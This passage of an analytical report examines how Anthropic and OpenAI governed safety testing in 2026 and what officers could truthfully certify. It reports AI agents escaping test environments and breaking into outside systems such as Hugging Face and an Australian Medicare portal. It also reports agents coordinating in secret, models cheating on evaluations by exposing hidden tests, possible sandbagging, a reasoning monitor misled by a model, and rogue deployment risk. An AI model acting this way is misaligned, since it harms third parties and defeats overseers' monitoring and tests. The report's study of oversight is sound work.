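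Outsiders could compare the old and new policies, but without test logs they could not check how serious the gaps were or whether there were only four. The account also does not say when staff noticed each problem or told the board. It is valuable mainly because Anthropic volunteered it, including the embarrassing part about test quality, which an outsider would have been unlikely to discover.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

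The failures of 2026 harmed other organisations. In several cyberattack tests, Anthropic's Claude models got onto the open internet and broke into real systems. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July.

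| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A model gains access to an outside system, and nobody at Anthropic notices |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic would disclose in July |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models have broken out of a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its old tests and stops all cyberattack tests the same day |
| 24 July | Staff have identified three incidents |
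| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, but can't reach one of them |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August | Staff discover the January incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its repairs and reports that most of the paused work has resumed |

Once Anthropic looked, it took only one day to find the three incidents, another three to notify the organisations, and a week in all to tell the public. But one incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and another for about seven. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. Representative Casar (2026) wrote to Amodei that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A legal deadline like New York's, which starts when a company determines that an incident has happened, would not have shortened those delays.

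Anthropic largely conceded the point in its post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its work to strengthen security that spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had relied mainly on the test environment's configuration to contain the models, and had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts (the records of what a model did) afterwards.

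Anthropic paused outside cyberattack tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Nolan (2026) noted that, among leading AI companies, only OpenAI had revealed such a pause before. Staff built an automatic monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now commit to practices that include checking before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, telling the model explicitly what is off limits, and monitoring the test as it runs.

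The August post also disclosed older problems in training. During a freeze on changes that began in April, staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the practice environments for faults, including broken tasks and ways to cheat. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use too long. An accountant would call this a deficiency in operation, because the warnings were correct and the reviewers overrode them.

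Anthropic had to correct its July account, which described three incidents found by searching 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It explained in a later assessment that the search had missed some runs, which contained the January incident. It said staff came across them in August while assembling transcripts for the nonprofit evaluator METR. The error came to light because an outside organization was going to look at the records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. If an officer had honestly certified in July that the search was complete, the certificate would still have been false.

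Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic said the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. According to criticism by Calvin that thezvi reports, Anthropic had also told Congress that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents and later backed away from that claim. The July dates for the review and the notices have held up better than the interpretation of the incidents, which is a good reason to keep dates and interpretation separate in anything an officer signs.

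The later assessment also tested whether Anthropic's new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another kind, which examines a model's reasoning afterwards, missed one of the three original incidents because the model's reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. Allfirst made a similar mistake when it relied on John Rusnak's own data.

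Separately, on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so sealing the test environment would not have been the remedy.

**What outsiders could check.** The organisations that Anthropic reached could examine their own systems. Anthropic also published the transcript of one incident, so researchers can test its analysis of that case. But Casar complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs that members of Congress requested and that, as a result, nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the incidents. He also said that it had not fully answered a question about when staff must escalate an incident to leadership or report it to the government. The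 July post gives the dates on which Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations, but does not say when Amodei, the board or the Trust learned of the incidents.

METR is in a better position. Its agreement to investigate the incidents initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

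### What the August Risk Report asserts

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August, two weeks after the first disclosure. It revealed an internal model more capable than any Anthropic had released, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The report covers the period up to 15 July, eight days before Anthropic began the review that uncovered the break-ins. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect a week before that cut-off, allows up to 30 days between a report's cut-off date and its publication. A report may mention later events, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it covers them completely. The gap is defensible, since officers who certify accounts also sign as of a fixed date, but a reader in August could easily have assumed that the report covered everything Anthropic knew by then.

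The policy attributes one judgement to identifiable officers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and the plans can proceed. The assessment rests on staff judgement. Its main argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) consists of eight claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert abilities, that harm from known misalignment is low, and that the staff's own analysis of the possible threats is sufficient. Some section headings include warnings that certain problems may be more common "than we believe", without specifying who "we" are. An officer could confirm from records that staff did the analysis and that colleagues reviewed it, but whether "unlikely" is the right word is a matter of expert opinion.

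Some of the report's statements are easier to check. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that these filters were not running on contractors' chats, about 133 million of them, from May 2025 until April 2026. The article considers this more serious than the finding that attracted most of the coverage, that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". For certification the article is probably right, because an engineer with access to the systems can establish whether a filter was running. An officer who had certified during those eleven months that the filters covered all use would have made a provably false statement. Outsiders could not have discovered the gap until Anthropic disclosed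 it.

According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. A certificate that covered only the conclusion would have left out METR's concerns about the methodology.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of its employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive this access and that the company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

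Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish what they find about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. The company can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms cover safety practices, which thezvi found missing from OpenAI's agreements with its assessors.

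METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Readers need to know an evaluator's level because they can infer very little from the absence of an unfavourable review if the company may block one.

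Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute, given that Anthropic has searched 481 million transcripts for a single type of failure.

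The inspectors in a bank work for the government, whereas METR was invited by Anthropic. Anthropic's published description of the arrangement sets out what METR may see and publish, but lists no controls that METR must test each year as a financial auditor would. Amodei seems to regard embedded evaluation and auditing as separate jobs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation require embedded evaluators and, as a distinct element, testing and auditing.

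## OpenAI: the safety committees and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic's directors and trustees normally read staff objections to a release after the chief executive has approved it. OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a release, but only if someone tells its members about a problem in time.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can stop a release

According to the Russian article *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in July, and other teams now do the work on biological and cyber risks. OpenAI disputes that it broke up the team.

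The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, but it approves the threat models, so it influences both what staff test for and how the company reads the results. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't name the members.

| Body | What it does | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation teams | Run the tests and write the reports | No |
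| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are enough | No, it only recommends |
| Chief executive or designated person | Decides, and accepts the remaining risk | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Oversees these decisions and can require reports | Yes |
| Full board | Can reverse a decision or order a different course | Yes |

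Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024. He left the committee that September, and OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Leadership would brief the members on the safety evaluations for major releases, and they could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

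The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee in October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Under the conditions that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings.

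These powers are strong on paper, but they depend on information that comes mostly from the executives whose decisions the committee reviews. Sarbanes-Oxley requires officers to certify that they have told the audit committee about serious weaknesses. OpenAI's framework does not require leadership to tell the committee that it has overruled the Safety Advisory Group or gone ahead without it, so although members can demand reports, they have to know what to ask for.

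### Rewriting the rules around Astra

When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the text before it had one. It seems not to have done so. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, declared Astra Critical for cyberattacks on 1 September, and was still working on a framework for its new training practices on 28 September.

The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company announced on 7 August that it was pausing internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls. OpenAI set out the safeguards it required in the same post that declared the model Critical. It can fairly claim to have followed the rule, but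 it had an incentive to be lenient because it was writing the standard for a model it already had and wanted to release.

Under the new requirements, automatic classifiers must check every token (small piece of text) that a model produces, with the goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. These checks are compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and Constantin reports that they add about 20 per cent to computing costs. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, however long that took.

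The Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework, but leadership decides on them too, so the person who has to follow the rules can change them, subject to the board.

The table gives the public dates for five episodes that tested these arrangements.

| Episode | Event | When OpenAI knew | Decision by the company | Outside notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Released 5 February | It denies a breach | Applied the High label before release | Safety report at release; press coverage of the complaint on 10 February |
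| Hugging Face | Attack of 9 to 13 July | 20 July | Pauses in training, described on 18 August | Public on 21 July; full report on 26 August |
| Medicare portal | June | August | No public date | Australia told in September |
| Escape during training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | An 11-day halt | Public by 25 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, dates unpublished | From the tests | October release shelved by 28 September | Press on 28 September; OpenAI's post on 18 November |

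### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI wrote in its safety report that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, was the first it was treating as High for cyberattacks. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and applied the label as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, then accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the label required. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued, as Fortune (2026) reported, that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

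The dispute is about one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. For models rated High for cyberattacks, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the next column, which describes the danger, OpenAI wrote that such a model could compromise the company's ability to control other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI replied that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both abilities. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report.

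The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, because the list of safeguards contains no such exception. OpenAI's reading fits the danger it described but makes the duty depend on an ability that the company had put on its research list in 2025, partly because its threat model was not yet mature. The requirement also concerns use inside the company, so whether OpenAI broke it depends partly on how widely its staff were using the model, which outsiders can't see.

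The framework lets the Safety Advisory Group settle doubts about whether a model is covered, but it has no such rule for doubts about what a safeguard requirement means. OpenAI published its interpretation when it released the model, so nobody outside the company could object beforehand. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites the case as part of a pattern in which commitments give way when they conflict with a launch.

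There seems to have been no public ruling on the complaint. When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

A similar complaint might be harder to bring today. In May, OpenAI (2026) designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that SB 53 requires. The *Preparedness Framework* also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Departing from one of those practices would not necessarily violate SB 53, though a misleading public statement about it still might.

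### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing several models on cyberattack tasks, including a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get out of the test environment.

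The blogger Dubach, using Hugging Face's timeline, dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, and announced this the next day.

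Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI needed another week to recognise that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events by then.

In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The outage, caused by the models under test, was a process flaw that somebody could have escalated before anyone outside the company was affected.

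The formal route might not have caught the problem, because reviews under the *Preparedness Framework* mainly concern models that OpenAI is about to deploy. The framework covers a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring was not running on the escaped model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If the same people underestimate a model when deciding whether it needs a review, they will skip the review that might correct their mistake.

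On 26 August OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, they were trying to get round the test, so their scores would have been poor evidence of how well they could do the tasks without cheating.

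OpenAI also worked with CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of the incident. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model that only its own staff could use.

For about two weeks, the company paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied this attack, and one that nobody has seen would be a harder test.

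### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company found out in August, reported it to Australia in September, and said in October that this was "not good enough".

OpenAI took at least a month, and probably longer, to notice the access. It may then have taken anywhere from a day to two months to tell Australia, because only the months are known. As with Anthropic's incidents, a legal deadline would not have made OpenAI notice sooner.

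California's and New York's laws direct incident reports to state offices, which would not have informed the Australian agency responsible for the portal. Hugging Face at least knew that someone had attacked it and could look for the intruder. A victim that hasn't noticed an incident depends on the developer to tell it, and OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for informing victims.

### The escape of 20 September

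OpenAI detected the next escape much faster. A research model in training got limited internet access by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

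The quick alert suggests that the repairs to monitoring had worked. But a model still found a way out two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so the repairs to containment had not worked. OpenAI had disconnected the models from the internet by the time training resumed on 1 October.

In November the company described a central system called Control Room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the software running a model must ask Control Room for permission before it produces an answer. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until someone restores it. That rule already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

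### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The decision may have gone further than the framework required. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI can address the danger of a misaligned model with one or more of five claims:

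- the model can't carry out the harm on its own;
- it applies human values in unfamiliar situations;
- it consistently follows instructions;
- people and monitoring systems would catch harmful actions in time;
- its surroundings leave it no way to cause the harm.

A model that exceeds its authorised scope undermines the third claim. Leadership could perhaps have released it anyway, relying on monitoring and restricted access.

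The circumstances also made caution easier. The report came eight days after the DNS escape, when OpenAI had already stopped training its most capable models and the Hugging Face attack had brought a Senate inquiry. OpenAI might have weighed the same test results differently under less scrutiny. It isn't publicly known whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay or whether Kolter's committee took part, so the case is better evidence that staff could report bad news than that the committees worked.

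The press reported the decision first, and OpenAI discussed it in *Managing frontier AI risk* about seven weeks later. OpenAI's promise to publish test results covers major deployments, so it doesn't require the company to publish results for a model it never releases, even though that model's failures might be useful to other developers.

### What a safety case would ask someone to approve

On the day of the Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI published its proposal on safety cases for training, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Someone would then have to decide, on written evidence, whether to keep training a model, as well as whether to release it.

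The initial guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of misalignment incidents. Under this outline, the approver would have to accept that the model can't easily escape or do harm during training, that staff are ready to respond if it tries, and that the company understands earlier incidents well enough to continue. The third judgement would have been hard to make before the July attack, since agents had already misused Artifactory in May.

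The framework gives examples of tests that could support such a case. Staff can pretend to be a misbehaving agent and see whether the monitors catch them. They can also run what OpenAI calls "canary evaluations", which test a model against weaker versions of the security controls. If the model gets past these, staff can treat that as a warning about the real ones. An approver could ask for the results of both tests.

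It is harder to conclude that the tests are enough, because a model becomes more capable as it trains, and evidence from the start of a run may be out of date by the middle. Approval would therefore need an expiry date, or a list of changes that would reopen the decision.

By November the company had put part of the idea into practice. The Insider reports that any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, but does not identify who approves it. Who approves it matters because a research manager who wants the results has a different incentive from a safety officer who doesn't depend on them. According to ITHome, OpenAI says that safety cases slow down releases.

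On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the first requirement would be to show that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. The article does not mention a body that would judge the proof.

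For now, the outsiders closest to this evidence are the four assessors OpenAI engaged in November. Under the terms thezvi quotes, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining claims that OpenAI's safety cases might also rely on: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not remove information merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts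 of interest.

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This rule would discourage the people most likely to know about a skipped test from coming forward. The Artifactory misuse in May, for example, might have come up in an ordinary staff chat long before anyone wrote a report.

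OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

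## What an officer could truthfully certify about a safety evaluation

At OpenAI, somebody must now approve a safety case before a model acts as an agent. If the chief executive also had to sign a statement about the testing behind that approval, with a penalty for signing a false one, they would need reasonable grounds for every assertion in it to sign honestly. In late 2026, an officer can have such grounds for reporting a test score, but not for promising that a model is safe.

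### Test scores and other reported facts

An officer can check a score against the logs, but the same model can have several true scores. OpenAI's headline figure for GPT-6 Astra was 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that measures how efficiently an AI system learns unfamiliar tasks. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the model got this score with a specialised harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. With the benchmark's standard harness it scored 62.7 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but the choice of harness can change the result of a cyberattack test in the same way. A company has a reason to quote the higher score when advertising a model and the lower one when hoping to stay under a safety threshold.

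Models also cheat, so someone has to decide what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol through its time-horizon tests, which estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR found that its estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

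An accurate figure can still mislead if the company leaves out its doubts. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". An officer could have defended the public statement by pointing to the estimate, but leaving out the doubt would have been harder to defend under a certificate like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, which also covers omissions.

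An officer can certify reported facts today if the certificate gives the model's version and equipment, all the runs, the treatment of cheating, and the company's uncertainty. Outsiders with enough access can check such a statement. In March, METR (2026) compared the public and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

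### Whether staff followed the procedure

An officer can use records to determine whether staff followed specific rules, but it is harder to certify that a review was meaningful when AI systems wrote the code and the analysis under review.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. They also studied code submitted to public projects run by 224 organisations. By mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of the early 2024 level for submissions with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest. But about four in five of the submissions without signs of AI use still got a formal review, the same share as before. A record of approvals would therefore look much as it did in 2024,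 although reviewers probably gave each line less attention. Public projects may work differently from the companies' own teams, and the number of comments is only a rough measure of attention.

AI agents are still unreliable at building tests. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 29 per cent of those that involved building environments for training and evaluating models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A tester who submits an agent's work without understanding it takes a risk, and so does an officer who relies on that tester.

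Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to check whether staff understand the work they approve. An independent auditor picks an experiment or a code change, studies it without telling the people responsible, and then calls them at short notice to a meeting that resembles a thesis defence. Staff may use AI to find documents but not to produce answers. For each important aspect, such as the design, how the code behaves or why the team made its main choices, at least one person must be able to explain it adequately. Nobody has to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, because the whole field lacks that knowledge.

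The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the staff can explain it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

A modest number of audits can find a widespread problem. If a share *f* of the company's work would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits all miss the problem is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. When only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance, and 17 audits would miss the problem 42 per cent of the time. An officer could truthfully sign that staff had passed 17 random audits, but readers could infer only that any problem was not widespread.

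Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a frontier developer, and the paper concedes that its grading rules need refinement in practice.

### Whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous model

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately perform worse (sandbagging). PulseAugur, a site of machine-written summaries, lists this among METR's concerns about the sabotage report. Alignment tests are weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. An officer can ask whether staff looked for signs of this, but can't rule out that a model noticed the test without showing it.

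Tests also become too easy. Once a model solves nearly every task, its score can't distinguish it from a much stronger model, and Anthropic has reported that its tests of AI research ability were close to that point. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. But people have to grade open-ended work by judgement, which can lead to disagreements that automatic scoring avoided.

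Companies also rely on their employees' opinions. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research drew partly on a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of the sample size, the coarse questions, Anthropic's framing of them, and METR's own earlier finding that people answer such surveys inaccurately. An officer could have certified that staff ran the survey and that the report stated the results correctly without having good grounds for the report's conclusion.

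The same problem arose in October. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It based this partly on an index of benchmark scores that had been rising 1.9 times as fast. Brinsa reports that other plausible assumptions about task difficulty gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

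Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that AI was speeding up research, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a separate report on where the company stood against its policy. McCandlish would be an obvious person to sign a certificate. If he had been required to certify that day that Anthropic was below the threshold, he would have been giving an opinion that other informed people disputed.

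Accounting standards constrain dishonest officers and also protect honest ones by letting them show that they applied the accepted test. Lam and colleagues warn that auditors without standard practices may face liability for false assurance, and officers certifying safety evaluations would face the same risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

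Tests can also overstate capability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks do this for messy real work. He points out that the length of task that agents at OpenAI completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart. This is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can often retry after a failure and so doesn't need a model that works four times out of five.

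An officer who can give only an opinion on whether the tests are adequate could still certify something narrower, such as that they have disclosed every serious objection to the tests that staff or outside reviewers raised and know of no other serious gap. This claim would concern the officer's knowledge and inquiries, and an undisclosed memo could prove it false.

### Whether the model is safe

In spring 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. An officer at one of these companies who certified that its models were safe would have had to explain why METR was wrong.

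An officer can truthfully certify a decision they made: "I have read the risk assessment, I accept the remaining risk, and I approved the release." This statement would remain true even if the model later caused harm, and it would make clear who approved the release.

### What an outside auditor could add

Brundage and colleagues describe what an audit could establish at each of their four assurance levels.

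| Level | What the auditor does | What an outsider could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system remotely for a few weeks or months and reads selected documents | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Spends months on records and staff interviews, and repeats a sample of the company's own tests | Staff ran the sampled tests as described and followed the release rules | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
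| 3, high | Monitors the company for years and may examine anything | The company very probably has no major undisclosed training run or serious safety gap | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Uses several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company complied, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper very roughly estimates that the first level costs $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the others several million a year. In January 2026 it projected that the second level would be achievable by the middle of the year.

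METR's September test of Claude Opus 5.5 resembles the first level. METR (2026) had remote access to the model for ten business days and ran five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR warned that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's study of research speed was closer to the second level because it spent 11 weeks on confidential data and interviews. However, that study examined only one question and did not try the unreleased models.

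METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could reach a well-informed judgement, but readers could not check it. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help competitors go faster, which would increase the danger. That is a reasonable argument, but secrecy makes the public more dependent on the honesty of the people who saw the evidence.

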